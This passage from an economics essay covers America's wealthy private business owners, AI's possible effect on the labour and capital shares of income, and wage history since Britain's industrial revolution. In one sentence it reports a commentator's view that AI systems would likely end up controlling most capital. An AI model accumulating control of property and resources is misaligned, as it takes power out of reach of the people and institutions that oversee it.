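| Restaurants | $2.4 billion | under $2 billion |
| Car dealers | under $1.7 billion | $5.2 billion |

A dental practice usually puts its owner in the top 1%, while the owner of a car dealership can reach the top 0.1%. A typical firm at the 0.1% level is a regional business with about $20 million in sales and 100 employees.

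### What is a firm worth if nobody sells it?

Tax returns record a firm's profit but not its price, so Smith, Zidar and Zwick's *Top Wealth in America* estimates the value of every American firm from its characteristics and divides that value among the owners.

The usual way to value a private firm is to look at similar companies that have a market price. Suppose listed companies in a trade sell for eight times annual profit. A private firm in that trade that earns $2 million would then be worth $16 million, minus a discount because private firms are hard to sell. If the right multiple were five, it would be worth $10 million before the discount. The inputs are also unreliable, since some owners understate their income to the tax authority and a loyal set of customers rarely appears in a firm's accounts. Asking the owners doesn't solve the problem, because only one in ten of the rich people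 whom the Fed's interviewers contact agree to take part, according to Zidar and Zwick in NPR's *The powerful millionaires hiding in plain sight* (2026). *The distribution of capital gains in the United States* (Campbell, Robbins and Wylde, 2025) builds newer valuations from details that firms now report when they file electronically.

The book's totals look a little high. Three million households with $25 million each would own $75 trillion, or 44% of all American household wealth. In the Fed's accounts, the richest three million households own about $73 trillion, if wealth falls off smoothly between the top 1% and the top tenth. Some of that belongs to households without a private business, since a quarter of those with more than $10 million own none. An average closer to $20 million would fit the Fed's figures better. Zidar and Zwick may value private firms more highly than the Fed does,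 or the rounded count and average may describe slightly different groups.

The two teams that estimate wealth from tax records now disagree only about the top 0.01%, or about 14,000 households, so their dispute hardly affects the count of rich dentists and car dealers. Saez and Zucman argue that Smith, Zidar and Zwick underestimated the shares that billionaires own by a factor of 2.1 and the interest-bearing assets of the very rich by a factor of 1.6. They say that correcting these errors brings the two estimates close together.

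### Do the profits come from the owner or the business?

Smith and colleagues used two groups of firms to test whether a business's profits continue after its owner leaves. They would if a business were like an index fund, which pays an heir the same dividends it paid the person who died.

The first group consisted of 765 firms in which an owner died between 2005 and 2010. Each of these owners was under 65, had earned more than $1 million in the year before death and owned at least a fifth of the firm. The researchers compared each firm with others in the same industry that had similar sales and an owner of similar age and income. Profits in the two sets of firms moved together for the four years before the death, which suggests that they would have continued to do so if the owners had lived.

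A sudden death can disrupt any firm badly, so the researchers also looked at 5,312 firms whose owners seemed to have retired. These firms had paid wages to at least one owner for four years in a row and then paid none for two years. In the table, profit per worker is profit divided by the number of workers the firm had before the owner left.

| Four years after the owner left | Deaths | Retirements |
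|---|---|---|
| Profit per worker at comparison firms | $38,401 | $59,996 |
| Fall in profit per worker caused by the departure | $20,591 | $37,210 |
| Fall as a share of the comparison firms' profit | 54% | 62% |
| Average stake of the owner who left | 65.7% | 75.2% |
| Estimated fall if all the owners had left | 82% | 83% |

The last row divides the fall in profits by the owner's average stake. Firms lost a little over half their profits after an owner's death. The Economist's *American capitalism is run by millionaires, not billionaires* reports a fall of four-fifths, which is an estimate of what would have happened if all of a firm's owners had gone. That estimate is imprecise because the sample of 765 is small, and the 95% confidence interval for deaths runs from about 36% to more than 100%.

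Other results support the researchers' interpretation. Deaths of majority owners harmed firms nearly twice as much as deaths of minority owners, and deaths of owners over 75, who have often stopped running the firm, had no measurable effect. The researchers averaged six estimates across different income groups to get 77%, which they rounded to three-quarters.

"Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century" estimates that about three-quarters of the profits top earners receive from private businesses are a return to human capital, meaning everything that leaves when the owner leaves. Suppose a dentist makes $1 million a year from her practice and then retires. If the practice treats as many patients as before but has to pay another dentist $750,000 to do her work, only $250,000 of profit remains. Most of what looked like profit was pay for her work. She had a tax reason to call it profit, since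 profits avoid some of the payroll taxes on wages.

Human capital here includes the owner's skill, reputation and contacts, and even a talent for winning favours from officials. Earlier studies of company bosses found much smaller effects, 10% to 25% of profits, but they mostly measured what happens when one salaried boss replaces another.

If AI could do the owner's work, the effect on the owner would depend on competition. A firm might earn $2 million, of which $1.5 million comes from the owner's work. If every competitor could buy the same skill cheaply, they would cut prices until that skill earned almost nothing, leaving the owner with something like $500,000. If a licence or a good location kept competitors away, the owner could keep the whole $2 million and work fewer hours.

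The firm's sale value could change even more. A buyer pays only for profit that will continue after the owner leaves. If that profit is $500,000 a year, the firm is worth $4 million at eight times profit, which would leave an owner with no other wealth below the $5 million line. If AI let the firm earn the full $2 million a year without its owner, and competition did not take that profit away, the firm would be worth $16 million. But AI could also wipe out the owner's income. Some of the human capital, such as patients' trust in a particular doctor, may be hard for AI to replace.

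### How the fortune builds up

A high income alone makes some owners wealthy, even if they never sell their firms. An owner who saves $200,000 a year and earns 5% on the savings has $9.5 million after 25 years, not counting the firm's value. The average firm with an owner in the top 0.1% made $1.6 million in profit a year, in 2014 dollars, and a typical one had only two owners.

Within the same industry, firms whose owners were in the top 0.1% by income made about $14,000 in profit per worker, compared with about $5,000 at firms whose owners were in the lower half of the top tenth. Smith and colleagues suggest that a skilled owner's time and personal relationships limit how far the firm can grow, so when demand rises the owner raises prices instead of hiring. Many of these businesses also serve one area, and their customers won't travel far for an alternative.

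Some owners get past that limit by reinvesting their profits in more locations. Dick Portillo opened a hot dog stand near Chicago in 1963, and by 2014 he had built the largest privately owned restaurant company in the Midwest. Karen Bentlage left college, built the country's second-largest distributor of tanning beds and put the proceeds into a chain of waxing salons. A second restaurant has to make a profit after paying its manager. Because that profit doesn't depend on the owner being there, a buyer will pay for it.

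Selling a business turns years of future profit into money the owner can spend or invest elsewhere. The buyer is often a private equity fund, which buys companies with investors' money and later sells them. The Economist notes that more business school graduates now look for small firms to buy and run instead of taking office jobs. More buyers should mean higher prices for owners who sell. But a fund that buys a hundred dental practices also collects the profits that might have made a hundred dentists rich.

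In some trades the law limits competition. Most American states ban or severely restrict direct sales by carmakers to the public, so a local dealer has to be involved. Beer distributors have similar protection. A dealership in a good territory is valuable partly because a competitor can't open one nearby.

Taxes also affect how much owners keep. An ordinary corporation pays tax on its profit, and its shareholders pay again when they receive dividends. The owners of a pass-through pay only once, through personal income tax. A 1986 law cut the top personal rate below the corporate rate, and owners responded by turning their companies into pass-throughs. The 2017 tax law cut taxes on both forms, and which one is taxed less now depends on the industry. Heirs also benefit from a rule called stepped-up basis. If a founder builds a firm from nothing to $10 million and leaves it to her children,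 they can sell it for that price without paying income tax on the gain, though estate tax might apply.

### Did the owners really get richer?

Zidar told Princeton that pass-through firms account for more than half of the rise since the 1980s in the share of income going to the top 0.1%. Part of that rise was a change in how income is reported. When a corporation becomes a pass-through, profit that used to stay on its books appears on its owners' personal tax returns, although the business hasn't changed. Owners also start taking their pay as profit instead of wages. Smith and colleagues followed 157,272 firms that made the switch, and in the first year wages fell by 2.3% of sales while profits rose by 1.7% of sales.

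They estimate that such reorganisation explains about 30% of the growth in top owners' business income between 2001 and 2014. The profits of firms owned by the top 0.1% grew by 240% after inflation over that period, or 178% excluding the effect of reorganisation.

These owners' income grew because output per worker rose and they took a larger share of it. The number of people working in their firms barely changed after adjusting for the reorganisation. At firms whose owners were in the top 1%, output per worker, measured as wages plus profits, rose from $33,000 to $43,000, and the owners' share of it rose from 37% to 48%. Owners' income per worker therefore grew by about two-thirds, while the pay of other workers grew by less than a tenth. Owners also took less of their income as wages and more as profit, but their share counts both, so this shift can't explain its rise. These owners received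 most of the gains from higher productivity long before advanced AI.

### Is this path open to many people?

In Chicago Booth Review's *Who Are the Multimillionaires Among Us?* (2026), Zwick said the research makes him optimistic that people can start at the bottom and become rich through entrepreneurship. The best evidence for this comes from Smith and colleagues, who linked people born between 1980 and 1982 to their parents' tax returns. They called a top earner self-made if the parents were outside the top 1% by income. Between 74% and 92% of the top-earning business owners met that definition, depending on how the researchers measured income and which income cutoff they used.

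The test is generous because it counts children of parents with an income of $400,000 as self-made, since those parents would not have been in the top 1%. It is also strict, because it excludes children of very rich parents who built their own businesses. The results mean that 8% to 26% of these owners came from the richest 1% of families, so a child from such a family was 8 to 26 times as likely to become one as an average child. The people in the sample were only 32 to 34 years old, and many heirs take over the family firm later.

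Most business owners never come close to $5 million. The median pass-through firm made a profit of about $12,000 a year, and a tenth of firms lost $30,000 or more. The median owner's share of the profits was about $3,000. These figures include side jobs and firms that exist mainly on paper, but Main Street millionaires come from this group. Even well-established firms close. In the study of owners' deaths, about 12% of the comparison firms, all of which had an owner with a very high income, had closed four years later.

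High earners also tend to start more profitable firms. Smith and colleagues ranked founders by their income in the year before they opened a business, and the top earners' firms were much more profitable in their fifth year. Those founders may have had more skill, better contacts or more money to spend, and the tax data can't separate these explanations. Whatever the reason, a stranger who copies Portillo's career should expect to do worse than Portillo did.

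The stories in the book have a similar bias. Tax records contain no names, so Zidar and Zwick found interviewees in other ways, including ownership records for yachts and private jets, which were unlikely to lead them to owners whose businesses had failed. Zwick also said that people with sadder or darker stories were less willing to talk, and the two relied more on other sources for those stories.

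### The rules that protect some owners

Smith and colleagues stress that their results show what owners earn, not whether the rest of society benefits. An owner's tax return looks the same whether he became rich by inventing a better way to freeze quiches, which makes customers better off, or by persuading legislators to keep competitors out, which makes customers worse off.

Car dealers are the clearest example. State laws originally protected dealers who had invested in selling a carmaker's cars from being undercut by the carmaker's own showrooms. Crane (2016), in *Tesla, Dealer Franchise Laws, and Politics*, argues that this reason for the laws has weakened because carmakers now face much more competition. ICLE's *The Middleman Tax on Car Buyers*, a brief from a think tank that favours free markets, describes the laws as a hidden charge on every buyer. The dealers' national association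 told Michigan Public (2022) that the laws stop manufacturers from setting monopoly prices and keep jobs local. The carmakers' wish to sell directly is some evidence against that defence, because they would use dealers without a law if dealers were the cheapest way to sell cars.

Owners have the political power to keep such rules. Zwick estimates that pass-through owners make up about a quarter of federal elected officials and 40% of state legislators, but only 2% to 3% of the population. Lobbyists spend about $2 billion a year on state governments, roughly half of what they spend in Washington, according to Moshary and Slattery. They find that car dealers lobby more after mergers that concentrate ownership within a state, probably because a few large owners can coordinate more easily than many small ones.

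Reviewers on the right and the left have noticed this. O'Neal, writing in a conservative publication, reads the book as a warning about crony capitalism. Jacobin's *American capitalism isn’t just billionaires* (2026) criticizes the left for neglecting owners who often spend their money on right-wing causes.

These protected trades matter more than their size suggests in determining who would stay rich in an economy full of cheap AI. Competition can take away the profit on a skill that everyone can buy more easily than it can take away a legal right to be the only seller in town. A car dealer, for example, could keep charging for the sale even if software did all the selling.

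## Would AI move income from workers to owners?

Between 2001 and 2014 the owners of successful private firms took a growing part of their firms' output, while their employees' pay hardly rose. AI could spread that pattern across the whole economy or reverse it, depending mainly on how easily machines can replace people. Economists divide national income into the labour share, which workers receive as pay, and the capital share, which owners receive as profit, interest and rent. The American labour share is now at its lowest since records began in 1947, but most of the fall happened before firms used much AI.

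### How easily can machines replace workers?

A carpenter with two hammers has little use for a third. If the number of hammers grows while the number of carpenters stays the same, hammer owners have to rent them out for less, and carpenters can charge more for their time. When capital and labour work this way, economists call them complements. Trammell and his co-author, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argue that capital and labour have always been complements.

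The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily firms can switch between the two. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, as in an example from Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, then s is about 2. If they use only 6% more, s is about 0.6. The standard formula for output is

Y = [b·K^((s−1)/s) + (1−b)·L^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1)),

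where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and b sets how much capital matters. Competition pays each machine and each worker what the last one added to output. Multiplying those payments by the number of machines and workers, and dividing one total by the other, gives

capital income / labour income = b/(1−b) × (K/L)^((s−1)/s).

More capital per worker raises the owners' share when s is above 1, where the exponent is positive, and lowers it when s is below 1, where the exponent is negative.

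Suppose an economy has a capital share of 40%, so that owners receive $0.67 for every dollar of pay, and capital per worker grows tenfold. If s is 0.6, the exponent is −2/3 and the ratio of owners' income to pay falls by a factor of 4.6, to 0.14, which is a capital share of about 13%. If s is 2, the exponent is 1/2 and the ratio rises by a factor of 3.2, to 2.1, which is a capital share of about 68%. The table also shows the effects on output and pay.

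| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share afterwards | Output | Pay per worker | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 13% | 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 0.55 times |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 68% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times | 5.9 times |

In the first row, owners have ten times as many machines but earn 45% less from them in total. Pay rises in every row, even where workers' share of income falls by half, because extra machines make each worker more productive.

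Most evidence puts s below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this result very robust for the United States. They also note that among the most advanced economies, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Yet the capital share in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40% for most of recorded history, despite enormous growth in the stock of machines. The usual explanation is that most inventions save labour. If machinery per worker rises tenfold and new methods let one worker do the work of ten, the formula's ratio of capital to effective labour stays the same.

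The economist Thomas Piketty disagreed, arguing in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that s has long been above 1, so that as the rich accumulate capital their share of income keeps rising until a war or some other shock destroys their fortunes. His main evidence was that the capital share dipped in the middle of the twentieth century, when Britain and France had unusually little capital. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital heavily in those years, and that the pattern reverses in calculations that leave out housing and allow properly for depreciation. They also point out that if capital could easily replace labour, accumulation alone could sustain growth and each new technology could speed it up permanently, yet growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

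### What if machines could do everything?

Trammell and Patel argued in a December 2025 essay that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future, because robots and AI could remove the shortage of workers. A robot that can use a hammer doesn't need a carpenter, so the millionth robot can be nearly as useful as the first. In the formula, s rises above 1, and the capital share then climbs towards 100% as robots multiply.

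They call this situation "full automation", though people might still work, perhaps for very high wages. The term requires only that every good or service can be automated or has a close substitute that can be, and that capital is abundant. The essay gives no date, but it cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate for when machines could do all human work was just after 2100. AI has improved very quickly since then.

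Workers' share of income could instead rise if some important work still needs people, as Trammell and Patel accept. As AI makes other things cheap, people spend a growing part of their income on whatever remains expensive. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and it is one reason haircuts cost more than they did a century ago although barbers are hardly any faster.

Ben Thompson thinks some such work will always remain. In *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his newsletter Stratechery, he argues that people value things because other people made them. He expects people to prefer human podcasters and human romantic partners, and cheap AI art to make human art more valuable. He also cites farming, which employed 81% of American workers in 1810 and employs about 1% today. Machines replaced nearly all of those workers, and their descendants found better-paid jobs that nobody in 1810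 could have imagined.

The farming example is less reassuring than it seems, because workers who left the land could do things that tractors couldn't, whereas under full automation machines could do the new jobs too. Thompson's case therefore depends on how much people will pay for work done by humans when machines can do it just as well. If people spent a quarter of their income on human work, and pay made up 80% of its price, the labour share would be 20%, which is far above zero but less than half of today's figure.

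Who would earn that 20% depends on which kinds of human work people pay for. In his favourite example, one podcaster can serve millions of listeners at almost no extra cost, so a few stars take most of the income. Nurses, teachers and waiters can serve only so many people at once, so pay would be spread much more widely if people spent their money on human care rather than on celebrities.

Thompson asks whether owning robots would matter if robots could meet everyone's material needs. It would matter to anyone without an income, because someone with no money can't buy even cheap goods. People without capital would need wages, charity or help from the state.

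### Would owners end up with everything?

Albrecht accepts that AI could make it easy to replace workers with machines, which could raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 70% or 80%. But he argues that the share would reach 100% only if machines could perfectly replace people in every task, or if capital kept growing without limit. Capital would grow without limit only if each new machine earned more than its loss in value plus the return savers require, no matter how many machines already existed.

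For example, suppose the capital share is 40%, the capital stock is worth three years of output and s is 2. A machine that costs $100 then earns about $13 a year. Each machine earns less as owners add more, but because s is above 1, its earnings stay above $5.30 a year. If machines lose 5% of their value each year and savers want a 3% return, each machine must earn $8 a year. Owners stop adding machines when the stock reaches nine times its starting size, and the capital share settles at 67%.

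This supports Albrecht, but the result is fragile. If AI doubled the productivity of the whole economy, the floor would double to $10.70, earnings would always exceed the $8 that owners need, and the capital share would climb towards 100%. Albrecht calls the zero-labour economy a knife-edge case, but in this example the large productivity gains widely expected from AI could bring it about, though only if s is well above 1.

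He also argues that fast progress undermines itself, because better models quickly reduce the value of existing AI equipment. He considers a loss of 30% a year plausible for advanced AI hardware. If savers also need a 3% return, a $100 machine would have to earn $33 a year. This makes AI a risky investment now, but it's a weaker argument for a permanent limit on the growth of machinery, because equipment becomes obsolete when the same computing power gets cheaper. If the price falls by 30% a year, computing power that costs $100 today will cost $17 in five years and will have to earn only $5.50 a year. Obsolescence therefore raises the return that owners need at any moment, but it doesn't stop the amount of useful machinery from growing.

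In *Dos Capital* (2026), a reply to both sides, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Albrecht asks how easily capital substitutes for labour in a scenario where it has already replaced labour entirely. That objection is fair if the subject is the next century, but Albrecht's middle scenario is more useful for the next two or three decades. In that scenario, machines replace workers more easily than they used to, capital's share of income rises to between 50% and 70%, and most people still earn wages.

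### Who would own the machines?

A high capital share would spread wealth widely if everyone owned a similar amount of capital, but Trammell and Patel think ownership would become more concentrated. About a quarter of Americans already own nothing or owe more than they own. Trammell and Patel also expect homes, most families' main asset, to fall behind other assets because houses aren't used to make computers or robots.

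The rich also tend to save more of their income and to earn higher returns, partly because many fast-growing private companies are open only to large investors. Between 1980 and 2010 America's largest university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, which Piketty attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Small differences in returns widen the wealth gap slowly. A fortune of $100 million growing at 7% a year starts out 100 times as large as one of $1 million growing at 5%, and after 50 years it is 257 times as large.

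Today, people can still become wealthy without inheriting money. A young person can save from her wages, which rise as others invest in machines, and founders with little money can build companies that overtake old ones. Trammell and Patel expect both routes to close, because wages would no longer be enough to make a fortune and the entrepreneurs would be AI systems that already have owners. Many of today's rich business owners would lose out too, since most of their profit comes from their own work and skill.

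The effect on the number of wealthy households could still be large, because Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher than 5%. Suppose capital earned 20% a year, nobody earned wages and a family spent $80,000 a year, roughly the median household income today. A family with $400,000 would earn as much as it spent. One with $1 million would pass $5 million in about 11 years. One with $216,000, the American median, would run out of money in a little over four years, even if it sold its home and invested the proceeds. Between a fifth and a half of American families have more than $400,000.

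The living costs in this example are too high if automation makes most things cheap, and governments would surely act before half the population went broke. But the example shows how the same economy could create tens of millions of new multimillionaires and leave a similar number of families with nothing, depending on what each family owned when its wages stopped.

Zvi agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, which he calls basic maths, but thinks their unstated premises are absurd. They assume that people would still own the capital and could make sensible decisions in a world full of more capable minds, and that governments and AI systems would respect property claims of any size. Zvi thinks AI systems would more likely end up controlling most capital, especially if the law let them own property. He also expects voters to demand massive redistribution if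 they still have power. Otherwise, he expects whoever has power to decide who gets what. Thompson also expects ideas about property to change greatly in a world of such abundance.

This objection applies most strongly to the scenario that Trammell and Patel find most interesting, in which heirs own whole galaxies. It applies less to the next 20 years, when courts will probably still enforce shareholders' rights. But it also weakens the advice some people draw from the essay, to buy as much stock as possible before wages disappear, because shares would be poor insurance against a change large enough to make property law unreliable.

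### Automation can make wealth itself pay more

Automation could enrich owners without replacing all workers, though neither side in that debate gives this much attention. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) argue in *Uneven Growth* that automation raises the rate of return on wealth.

In standard models, such as the Anthropic Institute's, the return on capital goes back to its old level in the long run and the productivity gains go to wages. This assumes that savers will supply any amount of capital at the usual return.

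Moll and colleagues think that fortunes are too fragile for that. People die, heirs spend the money and investments fail, so some large fortunes vanish every year. If automation means that the economy needs more capital, the surviving fortunes have to grow faster to supply it, which takes a permanently higher return. Their formula adds one term to the textbook rule r = d + c·x:

r = d + c·x + p·c·α.

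The letters d, c and x keep their meanings, except that d, impatience, now includes the risk of losing the fortune. The chance that a fortune vanishes in a given year is p, and α is capital's share of income after subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. If p is 1 in 25 and c is 2, raising α from 20% to 30% permanently raises the return on wealth by 0.8 percentage points. People who already own a lot gain the most, and owners receive some of the productivity gain that would have gone to workers.

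To see how large this could be, the researchers assumed that automation of routine jobs had caused the entire rise in the capital share of American non-financial companies, from 34.5% in 1980 to 42.8% in 2014. They also assumed that a machine does an automated task 30% more cheaply than a person. They then compared the economy before the change with the economy after it had fully adjusted.

| Calibrated effect of the 1980–2014 rise in the capital share | Change |
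|---|---|
| Productivity | up about 2% |
| Extra return that investors earn on wealth | up from 4 to 5.2 percentage points |
| Real wages at the 25th percentile | down 10% |
| Real wages at the 95th percentile | up 7% |
| Income of households below the median | down 5% to 10% |
| Income of the top 0.1% | up 55% |

With a fixed return on wealth, the same automation would have raised incomes at every level by 10% to 18%, so almost all of the difference between rich and poor in the table comes from the rise in that return.

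Income also becomes more unequal at the top. The Pareto exponent a falls from about 1.85 to 1.54, so among people above a given high income, the share who earn at least ten times that much doubles, from one in 71 to one in 35. The researchers calculate that this increase in inequality equals 70% to 75% of the actual increase at the top.

Actual returns have moved in the expected direction. The return on American business capital rose by one to two percentage points between 1970 and 2020, while the return on safe assets such as government bonds fell. Rich households gained from both changes, because they own businesses and borrow to own more of them. Moll and colleagues estimate that these households borrow about 30 cents for each dollar of their own money. Families with savings in bank accounts earned the falling return on safe assets.

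The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that automation caused the whole fall in the labour share, which is probably untrue. The researchers acknowledge this and add that higher price markups or lower taxes on capital would have widened the gap at the top in the same way. Top incomes also rose faster than they do in the model, so something else must have contributed.

Its result for wages might not apply to AI either. Machines that cut the cost of each task by only 30% add little output, so wages at the bottom fall. AI that cut the cost by 90% would displace the same workers but make everyone's purchases much cheaper, and real wages could rise even as owners took a larger share of income.

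### Has the shift begun?

In early September 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the American labour share at 52.8% for the second quarter, the lowest since its series began in 1947. GDN Online had reported an earlier estimate of 52.9% in August. The Bureau's November release, *Productivity and Costs* (2026), gives 53.0% for the third quarter as the record low. Government statisticians revised their output and pay figures back to 2021 between the two releases, which must have lifted the second-quarter figure above 53.0%.

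The labour share equals the cost of labour per unit of output divided by the price of that output. The Bureau's release gives an index of each, and scaling their ratio to the latest labour share gives the following series for businesses outside farming.

| Period | Labour share |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 56.5% |
| 2023 | 54.6% |
| 2025 | 54.2% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 54.0% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 53.4% |
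| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% |

More than half of the fall in labor's share of income since 2017 had happened by 2023, when most firms had barely begun to use chatbots. The share fell by only about 0.6 percentage points over the next two years or more of the AI boom, then by about a point in the middle of 2026.

Inflation caused much of that recent drop. In the second quarter of 2026, the prices that businesses charged rose at an annual rate of 7%, while hourly pay rose at 4%. Roytburg (2026) attributes much of the inflation to oil in *'I don't think there's a floor'*. American oil producers' extra profits count as capital income, so higher oil prices can lower the labour share without machines replacing any workers. In the third quarter, inflation slowed and productivity grew faster than pay. That is closer to what we would expect if AI were having an effect, but one quarter is weak evidence.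 Since late 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, the same as its average since 1947.

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the record low mostly predate the AI boom and came from a decade of ordinary automation, investment and tighter cost control, including less hiring after the pandemic. He doesn't expect the fall to stop at 50%.

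A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, has fallen for longer. It dropped from 58% in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026), which lists factory robots, weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. A year later it was 49.6%, and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). A fall of 1.8 points in one year would be more than ten times the average yearly fall since 1980. Some of it probably comes from the September revisions, since the Bureau's own labour share fell by only about 0.9 points over the same year.

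### Why the labour share is a poor gauge of AI

Many things besides AI change the labour share. Rising markups lower it, for example, because a firm that raises its prices without raising pay earns more profit from the same workers and machines. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's finding that housing and markups explain much of the measured rise in the capital share. Housing matters less for the Bureau's figure, which excludes owner-occupied homes.

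Pay and profit are also hard to separate. Nobody records how much of a self-employed plumber's income is pay for his work, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that he earns the same per hour as employees in his sector. When business owners take their pay as profit for tax reasons, that income moves from the labour share to the capital share.

AI equipment also distorts the labour share, because that share is calculated from output before depreciation is subtracted. A company whose $100 billion of chips lose 30% of their value each year needs $30 billion of annual income just to make up the loss, and all of that counts as capital income. If short-lived chips replace long-lived buildings and machines, the capital share will rise even if owners are no better off.

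The labour share could also stay steady while AI changed how pay is divided among workers. If AI cut the pay of junior programmers and raised the pay of senior ones by the same total, the share wouldn't change. Workers can also gain while their share falls. Axios reports that median household income rose by 39% after inflation between 1984 and 2024, even though workers' share of income was falling.

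### What a shift would do to the number of wealthy households

The median economist in Karger's survey expects the labour share to fall by ten points by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Axios puts a 6.6-point shift at $2 trillion a year, so a ten-point shift would be about $3 trillion a year if nothing else changed. If companies were valued at 20 times annual profit, that would add $60 trillion to their value and raise American household wealth by 35%.

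A household with the average fraction of its wealth in shares would become 35% richer, and one with half that fraction would become 17% richer. By the Pareto formula, 1.3 to 1.6 times as many households would have more than $10 million, even with no economic growth.

Workers would lose about $18,000 a year each. If companies paid out the extra profit to shareholders, the top tenth of households would receive about $180,000 each and the other nine-tenths about $4,400 each.

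These calculations leave out taxes and foreign shareholders, and they assume that none of the extra profit is spent replacing obsolete chips. They also assume that buyers will keep paying 20 times profit. If automation raises the return that investors demand, as Moll and colleagues expect, buyers will pay less and fewer households will pass $10 million, though just as much income would move from pay to profit.

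## Who gained from earlier booms?

Earlier booms usually made more people rich and increased the share of wealth held at the top. Workers' gains varied widely between booms. British wages lagged far behind output for two generations, American factory wages rose by about half in thirty years, and the incomes of China's poorer half grew fivefold. Much of the difference depended on who owned the new assets and whether growth still required more workers.

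### Britain's long wait for higher wages

In 1845 Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's co-author, wrote that English industrialists were growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, concludes that Engels was largely right about his own time. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46%, but real wages rose by only 12%. Wages then grew faster than output per worker, closing most of the gap by 1900.

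| Period | Growth in output per worker, a year | Growth in real wages, a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Someone who started work in 1800 at the age of 15 would have been 45 before the average real wage began to grow.

Business owners received most of the gains in the meantime. Workers' share of national income fell from about 60% to about 50%, and landowners' share also fell, while the profit share rose from 20% to more than 40%. Profit per worker across the whole economy roughly tripled. The yearly return on capital, before allowing for wear and tear, rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the mid-nineteenth.

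These owners resembled today's Main Street millionaires more than today's shareholders. Few of them held shares in companies. Before 1860 most capital income came from unincorporated businesses, and the railways were the only large corporations. Allen subtracts a salary for the owner's work before counting the rest as profit, but he notes that businessmen of the time credited their profits to their own skill.

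Nobody surveyed household wealth then, so there is no count of wealthy families to compare with modern counts. Profits on this scale must have created many new fortunes, but wealth did not spread far. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Piketty estimates that the richest tenth owned about 85% of British wealth in 1810 and just over 90% in 1910.

Allen explains the pause with a standard growth model in which only property owners save. Inventions made each worker more productive, and employers needed more machinery to take advantage of this. Machinery was scarce, so its owners earned high profits, which they reinvested. By the middle of the century there was enough machinery for wages to rise in line with productivity.

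The pause shows that owners can gain at workers' expense even when machines and workers are complements. Owners' share of income then rises if labour, adjusted for productivity, grows faster than capital. Under this adjustment, a worker who becomes twice as productive counts as two workers. On Allen's figures, capital per unit of adjusted labour fell by about 40% between 1800 and 1860, while profits rose from about a third of total wages to about four-fifths. Ignoring land, an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of roughly 0.4 would reconcile the two changes.

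Other historians blame bad luck, including poor harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept grain expensive until 1846. Allen accepts that these mattered but thinks they were incidental, because his model reproduces the pause without them. He also rejects the idea that an endless supply of farm workers held wages down. Only 36% of the British workforce worked in farming in 1801, compared with at least 75% in the poor countries that inspired that theory.

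Not everyone agrees that owners gained more than workers. The economic historian Gregory Clark thinks wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen's sources suggest. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, finds that labour's share of income barely changed, although real wages lagged behind output.

Both can be true because workers mostly buy things they don't make. Suppose a mill sells twice as much cloth per weaver at half the old price. The owner receives the same money and can pay the same wage, so the weaver's share of income doesn't change. If bread still costs what it used to, the weaver's living standard hardly changes either. Allen's figures suggest that prices explain part of the fall in labour's share. When he measures everything in the prices of the day, the share falls from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841, a smaller drop than in his main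 series.

The dispute matters for AI because the two accounts differ on who gains. In Allen's account, owners grow rich during the pause in wage growth, while in Crafts's, customers everywhere get cheap cloth and no group of owners gains much at workers' expense. A similar pause could follow if AI made software and legal advice very cheap while rent and childcare stayed expensive.

### Railways, oil and steel

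Workers fared better in the American boom of the late nineteenth century, the Gilded Age. The economist Clarence Long estimated that real wages in manufacturing rose by about half between 1860 and 1890. Farmland was plentiful, and employers competed for workers even as millions of immigrants arrived.

It also produced some of the largest fortunes in history. In 1892 the New York Tribune listed 4,047 American millionaires. A million dollars then bought about as much as $35 million does now. The country had nearly 13 million families, so about one in 3,100 was on the list. Today about one household in 400 has that much, judging by the Wall Street Journal's count of households worth more than $30 million. Fortunes of this size are therefore about eight times as common as at the height of the Gilded Age.

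The richest families' share of wealth has changed much less. George Holmes, a government statistician, estimated in 1893 that 9% of families owned about 71% of the country's wealth. His method was crude, but the figure is close to the 68% that the richest tenth own today.

The industrialists mostly got rich while their products got cheaper. The price of kerosene fell by roughly two-thirds between 1870 and 1885, as John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil took control of about nine-tenths of American refining. Families who lit their homes with kerosene saved money, but few owned any part of Standard Oil.

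### Counting American millionaires since 1983

*Household Wealth Trends in the United States, 1962 to 2019* (Wolff, 2021) provides the best evidence on whether a modern boom makes more households wealthy. Wolff used the Fed's surveys to count households above fixed wealth thresholds in 1995 dollars, which removes the effect of inflation. A million dollars in 1995 is worth a little over $2 million now, so his $5 million threshold is close to $10 million today.

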